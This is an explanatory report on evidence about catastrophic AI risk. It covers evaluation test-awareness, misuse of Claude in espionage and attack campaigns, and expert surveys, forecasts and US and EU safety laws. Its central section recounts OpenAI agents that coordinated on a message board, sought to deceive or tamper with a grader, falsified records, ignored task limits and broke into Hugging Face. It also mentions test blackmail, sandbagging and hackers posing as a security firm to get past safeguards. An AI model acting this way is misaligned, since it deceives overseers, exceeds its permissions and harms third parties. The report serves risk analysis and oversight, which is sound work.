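These experiments can show that a behaviour is possible, but one objection is that their artificial scenarios exaggerate the danger. Anthropic's models had few harmless options, Vaid's agents faced a check that honest work couldn't pass, and Srinivasan and colleagues set two goals that no program could meet. The results are therefore a poor guide to rates in ordinary use, and they don't show that 94% of the AI agents now working in companies would cheat. However, AISI has since disclosed that agents in one of its own tests took unauthorised action against real people and organisations.

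The opposite concern is that a model may recognise a test and behave better than it otherwise would. In one version of Anthropic's blackmail scenario, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of runs where it wrote that the situation was real and 6.5% of runs where it wrote that it was being tested. This difference is consistent with suspicion causing the better behaviour, but doesn't prove it.

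It can be difficult to hide a test from the AI system being tested. In April 2026 AISI placed an AI agent in an isolated test environment and tried to conceal where it was. The agent still identified the institute by name, identified one of the human operators and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

Test awareness could distort results in either direction. A model that thinks it is being judged may behave unusually well, while one that thinks the scenario is fiction may behave badly to fit the plot. A model that knows it is being tested could also deliberately hide its abilities in the biological and computer tests. AISI found that models can deliberately underperform when told to, but as of December 2025 it had no evidence of a model attempting this spontaneously.

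Comparisons within an experiment are more trustworthy than the rates themselves. Vaid's agents had no obvious reason to suspect a test more often when the record contained honest work than when it contained an accepted cheat, so suspicion is unlikely to explain the jump from 4% to 94%. Both figures could still be different outside a test.

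## Attacks and accidents that have already happened

In September 2025, Anthropic caught hackers misusing its model Claude to do most of the work in a spying campaign against about 30 organisations. Claude mostly did what the hackers wanted. In July 2026, by contrast, about 700 AI agents at OpenAI went far outside their task and attacked another company's computers, although nobody had asked them to. Neither event came close to a catastrophe.

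### The 2025 spying campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. People chose the targets, which included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Claude then looked for weaknesses, broke in and sorted the stolen data by its value to spies. The hackers got past its safeguards partly by claiming to work for a legitimate security firm.

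Anthropic estimates that AI did 80% to 90% of the hands-on work. In one example from its report, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the next step. Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful break-ins. Claude exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for instance by reporting stolen passwords that didn't work.

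The 80% to 90% figure excludes the work of setting up the attack. Jacob Klein, head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said that people had to build the software that directed Claude, and that this was the hardest part (CyberScoop, *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*). He thought the campaign would have taken a team of about ten without Claude.

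Outside experts had other doubts. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, said the techniques were off-the-shelf and already detectable, and that the report gave defenders nothing to act on. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared technical details privately. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency, credited Anthropic for the disclosure but said it was still unclear which tasks AI had really sped up. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use a closely monitored American model, and suggested they wanted people to notice.

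A day after publishing its announcement, Anthropic also corrected the claim that Claude had made thousands of requests per second. Claude had made thousands of requests, often several per second. The campaign is still good evidence that AI can carry out much of a real attack, but weaker evidence of how much AI helped the hackers, because almost everything known about it comes from Anthropic, whose product they used.

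### The cases Anthropic reported in 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers misuse that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. The table shows some of the cases.

| Who used Claude | Purpose | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Russian-speaking spies | Espionage against more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe | Stole emails from at least eight organisations and over 300,000 identity records from a North African agency |
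| Suspected affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters | Data theft and extortion | Took over a terabyte from one technology provider, including millions of payment card records |
| A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates | Espionage against about 50 organisations | Took student data from one company and citizens' records from a Southeast Asian agency |
| A French-speaking activist | Attacks on European parties, media and think tanks | Took about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions |
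| A group in northern Yemen | Guidance software for rockets and missiles | Test-fired one rocket, apparently without success |

In some of these cases, AI did more than answer questions. In one theft, criminals used AI agents for nearly all of the work and collected access credentials for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours. The Russian-speaking spies set up agents to rewrite their malicious software whenever security products detected it. People still chose the targets and reviewed what they had stolen.

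A Russia-based team used Claude to write software for attack drones that could select targets, including people, and detonate without human approval. The team tested the software in simulation and loaded some of it onto real circuit boards. Anthropic doesn't report that anyone used the drones in combat.

The report's five biology cases involve working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim any of them intended harm. One scientist spent weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Anthropic's safeguards confined this work to its weakest models, which gave limited, mostly clerical help. In another case, the much stronger Claude Opus 5 took about an hour to draft a complete grant application for research on the family of viruses that includes smallpox.

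These cases show why biological misuse is hard to identify, since the same research could help someone design a vaccine or a weapon. Anthropic doesn't think they show that a biological attack is imminent. The confirmed harm in the whole report is mainly stolen data and extortion, which is far less severe than mass casualties.

None of the misuse involved Anthropic's most capable models, Fable and Mythos, except for one case in which people copied a model's abilities. The stricter safeguards on those models may be working, or Anthropic may have missed some misuse.

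### How OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

The OpenAI incident began with a test of hacking ability called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a program through a specified weakness and retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI had reduced the usual safeguards to measure what the models could do, but it intended the agents to work alone and without internet access.

The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks are impossible because the programs can't be broken into in the intended way. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other during the incident were among those 198.

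OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. In May, agents in training began leaving messages for each other in a shared software store, and some found a way onto the internet. An internal team saw some of this activity in late May. But when the store broke down in early July, the people in charge of the response didn't know about the messages. They rebuilt the store, which erased the messages, and the tests resumed.

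The agents had a new message board by 8 July. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, later spent six days at OpenAI studying what happened next. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could already use.

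Within hours, the agents worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But they had read the research paper about the test and concluded that the automatic grader would also check how they got the flag. So they looked for ways to deceive the grader, tamper with it or change the records of their own actions. One agent sent out hundreds of assignments. Others ran experiments that could ruin their own chance of passing, because the results might help the group.

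All this effort was unnecessary, because OpenAI's version of the grader didn't check how an agent had found the flag.

On 10 July, an agent found working login credentials exposed on the internet for Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents broke in the next day to look for data that might reveal how the grader worked. Of the 533 agents that had already been active on the message board for several hours, more than 90% quickly joined the attack.

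The agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, gained full control of one and obtained a limited amount of private data. Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026) reports that they also broke into an account belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company. Activity fell on 12 July, when many of the agents' runs ended for reasons METR couldn't determine. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July.

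Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI still hadn't noticed what its agents were doing. They had moved on to the company's own research systems, where they gained full control of a group of computers on 19 July. OpenAI investigated after a security alert that day, and two days later it announced that its models were responsible.

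### What the agents were trying to do

The models write out their reasoning as they work, so investigators could read why the agents joined in. Many agents noted that Hugging Face was outside their task. One stopped for this reason but resumed after another agent posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. It treated the message as permission, although no person had given permission. Other agents refused to take part, and one of them called the attack "clearly unethical".

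At least 20% of the agents METR studied showed a clear interest in altering their own records, and about 7% falsified part of them. These falsifications were small tests. In the cases METR saw, the agents were trying to fool the grader rather than the people supervising them, but a method that fools one could also be used on the other.

OpenAI traces the behaviour partly to training. One training run that contributed to the research model rewarded increasingly elaborate cheating. OpenAI also believes training some agents to work in teams led other agents to cooperate when they were meant to work alone.

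The incident is a real example of what Omohundro and Bostrom predicted. The agents sought access and information because these were useful for another goal. It is also a much more serious example of misalignment than Thorstad's simulated agent with a bucket on its head. But the agents' goal was to pass a test, and there is no sign that they sought power over people.

The loss of control was also temporary. OpenAI could stop the agents once it knew what they were doing, but it didn't find out until 11 days after the message board returned.

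OpenAI argues that its normal safeguards would have made a large difference. In a later test, the instructions and software used in ChatGPT made models over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure. OpenAI also found that its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. Both results are encouraging, but OpenAI produced them when it already knew what behaviour to look for.

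### Similar incidents and the European inquiries

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own hacking tests. In six of them, Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

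These incidents were milder than OpenAI's. Anthropic had asked the models to attack fictional companies and told them that they had no internet access, so the models may have thought the real systems were part of the exercise. Six in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but that isn't the risk of such a break-in when a model can reach the internet, because a model in a properly sealed environment can't attack a real company, however it behaves.

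In October 2026, Henna Virkkunen, an executive vice-president of the European Commission, said that the Commission's AI Office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about security, outside evaluation and monitoring. The office sent the requests after finding the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which cites Euronews. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the EU's AI Act applies to these incidents, and that some argue its research exemption covers them.

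On 6 December, the European Commission was still assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. According to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), it could open formal investigations that month, which could lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales.

### Could a swarm take over the internet?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks a similar incident could soon be far worse. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published that September, he worries that within six to 12 months, a group of agents like OpenAI's could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers under common control. He says this could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and cites the risk as a reason to slow AI development.

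| | What happened in July 2026 | What the forecast assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | About 700 agents attacked a company outside their task | More capable agents will be about as misaligned |
| Capability | The agents broke into a few organisations | Agents will be able to break into a huge variety of systems |
| Spread | The attack faded after many of the agents' runs ended | The botnet will survive attempts to shut it down |
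| Defence | Hugging Face cut off access within days | Defenders around the world will fail to stop it |

The assumption about behaviour has the most support, because the agents cooperated in an attack they recognised as outside their task. But future agents may be less inclined to do this, because OpenAI has since tightened its monitoring and begun training models to stop when a task is impossible.

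If the pace AISI estimated continues, the hacking tasks that AI can complete will be about 2.4 times as long in six months and nearly six times as long in a year. Nobody knows whether that would be enough to take over the internet.

The assumptions about spread and defence are the weakest. OpenAI's agents ran on the company's own computers, so it could switch them off. A persistent botnet would have to keep working after such a shutdown, either because the agents had copied themselves elsewhere or had left behind software that ran without them. It would also have to survive while companies and governments repaired their systems. The agents in July weren't especially well organised. Some ignored requests to pause and blocked each other's work, and METR found no sign that, by 13 July, they had achieved their original aim of fooling the grader.

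OpenAI expects many other models, including open ones, to reach similar capabilities soon, and warns that people may use them for deliberate attacks. An attacker could instruct a swarm of agents to spread and survive, whereas OpenAI's agents had no such instructions.

Amodei's scenario is therefore possible, but the July incident doesn't show that it is likely, and he gives no probability. Even if it happened, hundreds of billions of dollars in damage would be below the trillion-dollar threshold in Carlsmith's fourth premise. It would be a global disaster, but people could recover from it.

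### Why incidents don't give a probability

A single well-documented case proves that something can happen. Estimating how often it happens also requires knowing how many times it could have happened and how many cases nobody found or reported.

Anthropic says the cases in its September report are its most notable and not typical misuse. The company can only see what people do with Claude, so it would miss anyone who switched to another model. Anthropic also studied 832 accounts it had banned for computer-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. A rise in the number of bans could mean more attackers or better detection.

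Companies also control much of the evidence about their own failures. METR took no payment from OpenAI, and says that its report notes anything important that OpenAI removed. But the agreed scope left out how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern and how well OpenAI's safeguards worked. METR also admits that trying not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of its decisions about the report.

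There was so much material that METR had to rely on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of it, even though other copies of the same model had taken part in the attack. METR found mistakes in the analysis and could not rule out that the copies it used had misled it.

Some incidents may never come to light. Anthropic found its three only because OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look.

The lack of a catastrophe so far is weak evidence of safety. If the chance of one were 10% a year, there would still be a 73% chance of three years passing without one. AI agents have been able to carry out attacks like those of 2026 for much less than three years. Their abilities are also still growing, so even a long safe period with older models would be little evidence that newer ones are safe.

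According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens of other cases in which agents at the major AI companies clearly violated people's intentions. It wants companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth. If companies also recorded how many agents they ran, and with what access and safeguards, researchers could begin to estimate how often such incidents happen and whether the rate is falling.

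## What experts and forecasters expect

Recorded incidents don't give a rate for AI catastrophes, so most published probabilities come from asking people. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts how likely each of 24 AI risks was to cause a catastrophe by 2030. The average answer for the two highest-rated risks was about one in five. A loss of $100 billion was enough to count as a catastrophe, which helps explain why these figures are much higher than most estimates of human extinction.

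### Three rounds and two futures

The study used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then change their answers. The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025. The method can clear up misunderstandings, and anonymity makes participants less likely to defer to a famous colleague, but the method can't correct a mistake the whole group shares.

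For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once assuming that governments and organisations took no new measures against AI risks, and once assuming that they took cost-effective ones. The percentages below are the average number of points they gave to the catastrophic level.

| Risk | No new measures | Cost-effective measures | Experts with relevant knowledge |
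|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 120 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 84 |
| Power centralization | 18.0% | 11% | 80 |
| Misalignment | About 17% | 9% | 125 |
| Competitive dynamics (an AI race) | 16.6% | 7% | 68 |
| Inequality and unemployment | Between 11% and about 19% | 11% | 66 |

New measures lowered the figure for inequality and unemployment to 11%. The largest reductions for any risk were 8 to 10 points, so this figure can't have started much above 19%.

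Some of the categories overlap. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers deliberate use of AI to do harm. "Dangerous capabilities" covers mass harm from abilities such as deception or weapons design, whether the cause is misuse, misalignment or an accident. An engineered virus could count under both.

The experts estimated that 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if nobody took new measures. The researchers warn against combining these figures into one total in MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026). If 18 separate risks each had a 10% chance and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. If all 18 described the same event, it would be 10%. The real risks are somewhere between these two cases, and nobody asked the experts how much they overlap.

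The order of the risks is also uncertain. Saeri and colleagues give a plausible range of 16.9% to 26.4% for dangerous capabilities and 12.1% to 24.8% for power centralization, so a slightly different group of experts could have reversed their order. These ranges reflect only differences among the participants, so they don't account for the possibility that the whole group was too worried or not worried enough.

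The survey may overstate how worried experts are. Some of the experts nominated themselves, and people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be unusually concerned about it. The experts also rated only the risks they had worked on. The estimate of a 12% chance of catastrophe from environmental harm, even with new measures, comes from just 34 people who said they had relevant knowledge.

One question avoided the last problem by asking everyone to choose their top three concerns from the full list. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8% of the experts, followed by power centralization at 23.5% and disinformation at 22.1%.

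### When $100 billion counts as a catastrophe

Saeri and colleagues used one scale for ten kinds of harm, including deaths, financial losses, damage to democracy and loss of privacy. They counted more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses and a global collapse of democracy each as catastrophic. They acknowledge that these may not be equally bad. Permanent authoritarian rule, for example, might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

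The financial threshold of $100 billion is only about 0.3% of what the United States produces in a year, so a mild recession caused by AI would meet it. But the experts' scale described that figure as "Economic collapse to global economic collapse". Experts who went by the description would have pictured something much worse than those who went by the number.

One expert pointed out that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 a year were out of work for a year, their lost pay would reach the catastrophic level, even in a flourishing society. A million people is only about a seventh of the number of Americans unemployed in November 2026.

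Another commenter put the catastrophic level for cyberattacks at "$20b per year", presumably by spreading $100 billion over the five years, and thought that attacks involving AI already cost far more than that. On this reading, the catastrophe is already under way, so its probability should be close to 100%.

A few extreme answers can change an average a lot. If nine experts say 5% and one says 65%, the average is 11%, although nobody gave an answer near 11%. The median, or middle answer, is still 5%. Saeri and colleagues report averages and found that experts disagreed sharply about how likely the catastrophic level was.

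The scale also counted losses without subtracting gains. MIT FutureTech, the research group that led the study, says the question was how likely each level of harm was "to occur from" a given risk. An economic boom that made most people richer could therefore still count as a catastrophe if the people it displaced lost enough.

### Did the experts rate unemployment?

The experts did not give a probability for mass unemployment alone. They saw the category under its full name, "Increased inequality and decline in employment quality", which is shortened to "Inequality and unemployment" in the charts. Its description included automated jobs, worse jobs and workers who depend on exploitative employers. An expert could have expected a catastrophe in this category because AI made its owners enormously rich, even if everyone else stayed in work.

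With new measures in place, raters put the chance of catastrophe at 11% for the category that includes unemployment and 9% for misalignment. These figures don't establish that experts fear unemployment more than misalignment, because the difference is only two points and a different group rated each category. Some catastrophes from misalignment would also fall under dangerous capabilities, which had a 12% chance. Lost wages could also reach the financial threshold of $100 billion much more easily than any cause could reach the threshold of a million deaths.

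If the scale is read literally, the figure for jobs might be too low. In the substantial scenario that Korinek and colleagues modelled, US unemployment in 2030 is 0.8 percentage points higher than it would be without AI, which means about 1.4 million more people out of work. If each had earned $75,000 a year, they would lose about $105 billion in a year, which is above the threshold. But few people would call an unemployment rate of 4.6% a catastrophe. Many of the experts probably either pictured something worse than the dollar figure required or thought even this much job loss was unlikely, and the averages don't show which.

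The experts in the study estimated that cost-effective measures would cut the chance of catastrophe from competitive dynamics by more than half, but the chance from power centralization by less than two-fifths. One expert explained that the companies developing AI are often the best placed to capture its benefits, which gives them more power to keep doing so. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the project's own summary, suggests that such problems may need competition policy and labour protections as well as safeguards on AI models.

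Even this comparison is rough, because the researchers deliberately described the measures only briefly. One expert may have imagined a few company policies while another imagined an international treaty.

### From a million deaths to extinction

Forecasters who use a stricter definition of catastrophe give much lower odds. In 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together experts and superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records in earlier forecasting contests. They spent months making predictions and trying to persuade one another. The tournament defined a catastrophe as an event that kills more than 10% of humanity, or about 800 million people, within five years. The table shows the median forecasts for AI.

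| Outcome caused by AI | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Over 10% of humanity dies, by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| Over 10% of humanity dies, by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| Human extinction, by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

The AI experts thought a catastrophe by 2100 was about 34 times as likely as one by 2030. They thought extinction was a quarter as likely as the death of a tenth of humanity.

The choice of forecasters affected the estimates about as much. The superforecasters and AI experts answered the same questions, but the experts' estimate of the probability of extinction was nearly eight times as high, and months of debate didn't close the gap. The Forecasting Research Institute, which organised the tournament, later had a small group of people worried about AI spend weeks debating a group of sceptics. The worried group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe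 by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%.

Saeri and colleagues argue that their lower threshold helps explain why their experts' figures are so much higher than the tournament's. It surely explains part of the difference, because the tournament required 800 times as many deaths as their threshold of one million, and their experts could also count financial losses. They add that their results agree with those of forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude", which means within a factor of ten, so a 20% chance would count as agreeing with a 2% chance.

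The wording of a question can change people's estimates of the same outcome. In 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Some estimated the chance that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and their median answer was 5%. Others estimated the chance that this would happen because humans were unable to control advanced AI, and their median answer was 10%.

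The second outcome is only one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more likely. Its figure may be higher because the two groups differed by chance, or because naming a specific cause can make an event easier to imagine. Either way, these researchers didn't have precise probabilities in mind before the survey. The average answer to the first question was about 16%, three times the median, because some people gave very high figures.

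### How earlier AI forecasts turned out

Some of the tournament's shorter-range forecasts can now be checked. In 2022, the superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. The AI experts gave it an 8.6% chance. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Both groups also underestimated progress on several standard tests of AI, the superforecasters by more than the AI experts.

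This weakens the case for trusting superforecasters over AI experts on this subject. It doesn't show that their estimate of extinction risk is too low, because a system can become better at mathematics without becoming more likely to kill people. The Forecasting Research Institute found no clear link between people's accuracy on short-range questions and how worried they were about extinction.

Forecasts about jobs have sometimes overestimated how quickly AI would replace workers. In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton said that medical schools should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten. AI became good at reading many kinds of scan, but hospitals were still short of radiologists nearly a decade later. Radiologists also consult with other doctors and perform procedures, and cheaper, faster scans can increase demand for their work.

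These examples suggest that it is easier to underestimate what AI will be able to do than how quickly employers will replace people with it. But there are only a few of them, and most predate today's AI agents.

### Half of entry-level office jobs

In the best-known recent forecast of job loss, Amodei told Axios in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise US unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years.

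The five years end in May 2030, so it's too early to call him wrong. But unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, and it would have to rise to 10% by May 2030 to reach the bottom of his range. That would be close to the 11.9% in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario. His forecast is also hard to score because he said what could happen without saying how likely it was, so unemployment of 5% in 2030 would not prove that there had been no danger.

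Amodei knows more than most people about what AI systems will soon be able to do, but he has no special knowledge of how quickly hospitals, banks and law firms will reorganise their work. His company, Anthropic, also gains if customers believe its AI can replace staff, although warnings about job losses might lead to regulation that would cost it money.

AI researchers expect full automation to take much longer, but their answers depend heavily on the question. In the AI Impacts survey, they gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. When asked about every occupation instead of every task, they gave a 50% chance by 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so the 69-year gap is hard to explain. Respondents may think of an occupation as more than its tasks, or they may find it harder to imagine machines replacing all surgeons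 than automating every operation.

The researchers' 50% date for tasks also moved from 2060 to 2047 in the year between two AI Impacts surveys, which makes it a poor basis for deciding when to prepare.

Economists don't agree on a forecast either. Korinek and colleagues note that published estimates of AI's effect on productivity differ by orders of magnitude, and that predicted effects on employment range from negligible to catastrophic. In 2023, several banks and consulting firms expected AI to raise annual growth in output per worker by about 1.5 percentage points. That is close to the substantial scenario and far above Acemoglu's estimate.

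The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a regular panel of economists, computer scientists, policy researchers and people who work in the AI industry. In 2025, the panel's median expert predicted that workers would use generative AI in 18% of US working hours in 2030, up from about 4% in late 2024. That would put AI use between the substantial and extreme scenarios. But workers who use AI are still employed, so the forecast is weak evidence about unemployment.

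### What the public expects

Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 US adults. They asked when AI would be able to do each of eight increasingly difficult mental tasks, how widely people would use it and how much it would raise productivity. They also asked whether AI would replace workers or help them, and how long a displaced worker would need to find a new job. The researchers then entered the median answers into their economic model.

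The result was close to the substantial scenario, in which employment in cognitive occupations is 4% lower in 2030 than it would be without AI. The typical American therefore seems to expect much more change than Acemoglu does and much less than Amodei warned of.

The GDP and unemployment figures come from a model, so this isn't quite a public forecast of either. The combination of median answers may not match what any actual person believes. Suppose three people estimate what share of work AI can affect and what share of that work will actually involve AI. The first answers 10% and 90%, the second 50% and 50%, and the third 90% and 10%. Multiplying each person's two answers gives 9%, 25% and 9%, so two of the three expect AI to be involved in only 9% of all work. But the median answer to each question is 50%, and multiplying the medians gives 25%.

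The survey is still useful evidence of what people expect, which can affect what they study, how they vote and whether they save. Most of the public has no special knowledge of AI or labour markets, so their answers are weak evidence about what AI will do. The answers also varied widely, and a middle result doesn't mean most people hold a middle view.

### Rankings without frequencies

Nobody can check a 21.5% chance of catastrophe against past cases, as analysts can with estimates of asteroid impacts. Peter Slattery, who co-wrote the Delphi study, said its findings show what experts think deserves attention now. "We're not saying these things are definitely going to happen," he told Burnham in *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*.

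The study is useful for that purpose. Weapons and cyberattacks ranked near the top whether experts estimated probabilities or picked their main concerns, so their high rank is more believable than the exact figure of 21.0%. Power centralization also ranked high on both lists. The comments are useful too because they show when experts who appear to disagree about the future are only using different definitions.

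The probabilities could also be out of date. The experts gave their final answers in November 2025, eight months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Saeri and colleagues propose repeating the survey over time, which would show whether incidents like this change experts' minds.

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) identifies a more basic problem: people can't give a probability to a disaster they haven't imagined. Drug regulators may not know how often a new medicine will damage the liver, but they know what liver damage looks like. With advanced AI, analysts can't list everything that might go wrong, and they tend to expect future disasters to resemble past ones.

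Carpenter and colleagues propose a remedy borrowed from terrorism insurance. A US government programme has asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta. The scenario specifies even the street corner and the wind speed. Under the proposal, one team would write similarly detailed scenarios about AI disasters, and a separate team of insurance specialists would estimate the probability and cost of each, so that the writers wouldn't judge their own work.

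If forecasts described detailed scenarios instead of using vague phrases such as "economic collapse", everyone would be judging the same event, though the probabilities would still be matters of judgement. A scenario about mass unemployment would have to specify how many people lost their jobs, for how long, and what their government did about it. This could make some fears look less likely, because a detailed scenario shows every step that has to go wrong.

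## What laws and company rules treat as catastrophic

AI safety laws cover fewer routes to catastrophe than researchers do. The laws in California and New York cover weapons, serious crimes committed by unsupervised AI, and systems that escape control. The European Union also covers large-scale manipulation. None of these laws lists unemployment as a catastrophic risk. Plans for responding to mass job loss are only proposals, mainly about taxes, benefits and retraining.

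### Fifty people or a billion dollars

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires the largest AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that an advanced model will contribute to a single incident with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage. The model must also do at least one of these things in the incident:

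- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

These thresholds are far lower than the ones researchers use. Bostrom and Cirkovic's example of a global catastrophe is a pandemic that kills 10 million people, which is 200,000 times the legal minimum. The 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway killed 13 people and severely injured around 50 others, so a similar attack could qualify if an advanced AI model had given the attackers expert help. A low threshold makes sense in a law that mainly requires disclosure, because the public needs warning well before millions of lives are at risk.

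Most of the duties in California's AI safety law apply to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have used more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model. That covers about five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, according to Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law*. Each must publish a safety framework and follow it, and summarise its risk assessments when it releases a new model. It must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. The law protects employees who report dangers, but it doesn't let the state block a model's release. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of a covered company's annual revenue.

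The clause on cyberattacks covers only attacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, so it may not cover a criminal who uses AI to do $2 billion of damage but directs each step. In one example from the spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025, a person spent only minutes reviewing hours of Claude's work. Lawyers could argue about whether that counts as meaningful oversight.

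Whether an incident counts as catastrophic depends heavily on the size of the harm. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without permission and arguably evaded the company's control, which resembles two of the three listed causes. But nobody was hurt, and there is no sign of damage close to $1 billion.

Companies must also report certain "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days of discovering them. Most kinds involve death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. But a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring also counts, even without injury, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke it doesn't count. The July incident might fit, since some agents falsified their records and OpenAI was testing their hacking skills rather than their honesty. But the agents were trying to fool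 an automatic grader, and it is debatable whether that counts as getting around OpenAI's controls.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act now uses the same definition of catastrophic risk as California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original version in December 2025 and an amended one on 27 March 2026. The original threshold was 100 deaths or serious injuries, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amendment therefore broadened the definition, but it also removed a ban on deploying some dangerous models and an audit requirement. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the two states' required safety frameworks and transparency reports as identical.

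New York sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents. *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026) gives a developer 72 hours to report a critical safety incident once it has good reason to believe one has occurred. Both states require developers to warn the authorities within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

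### Why layoffs can't meet the definition

Mass unemployment doesn't meet the definition in California and New York. Lost wages aren't deaths or injuries, and they aren't property damage in any ordinary sense. AGORA's text includes intangible property, so a lawyer might argue that a lost career counts. But millions of layoffs at thousands of firms aren't a single incident, and a firm that lawfully replaces its accountants with software hasn't helped build a weapon, committed a crime or lost control of a model.

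Even deaths caused by unemployment wouldn't count as catastrophic, because they wouldn't come from a single incident. At the rate seen among the displaced men in Pennsylvania, 10 million lost jobs would mean about 15,000 extra deaths a year, which is 300 times the legal threshold.

The laws also exclude falls in the value of company shares. A stock market crash that wiped out $1 trillion wouldn't qualify, even if an AI system caused it by attacking a bank. Damage to the bank's own property could still count.

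The requirement for a single incident also excludes gradual disempowerment. Power concentration is mostly outside the definition too. The laws exempt lawful activity by the federal government, so they wouldn't cover a government that legally used AI to watch its citizens and make itself hard to remove.

### Systemic risk in Europe

The EU's AI Act uses a broader term, systemic risk, and sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage. The definition, which accompanies *Recital 111*, covers risks specific to the abilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. Such a risk must significantly affect the EU market, either because many people use the models or because of harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread widely through the businesses that build on the models.

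The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of California's threshold. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety rules expected the rules to apply to about five to 15 companies. They warned that hundreds of models could pass the EU threshold within a few years, including many no longer among the most advanced.

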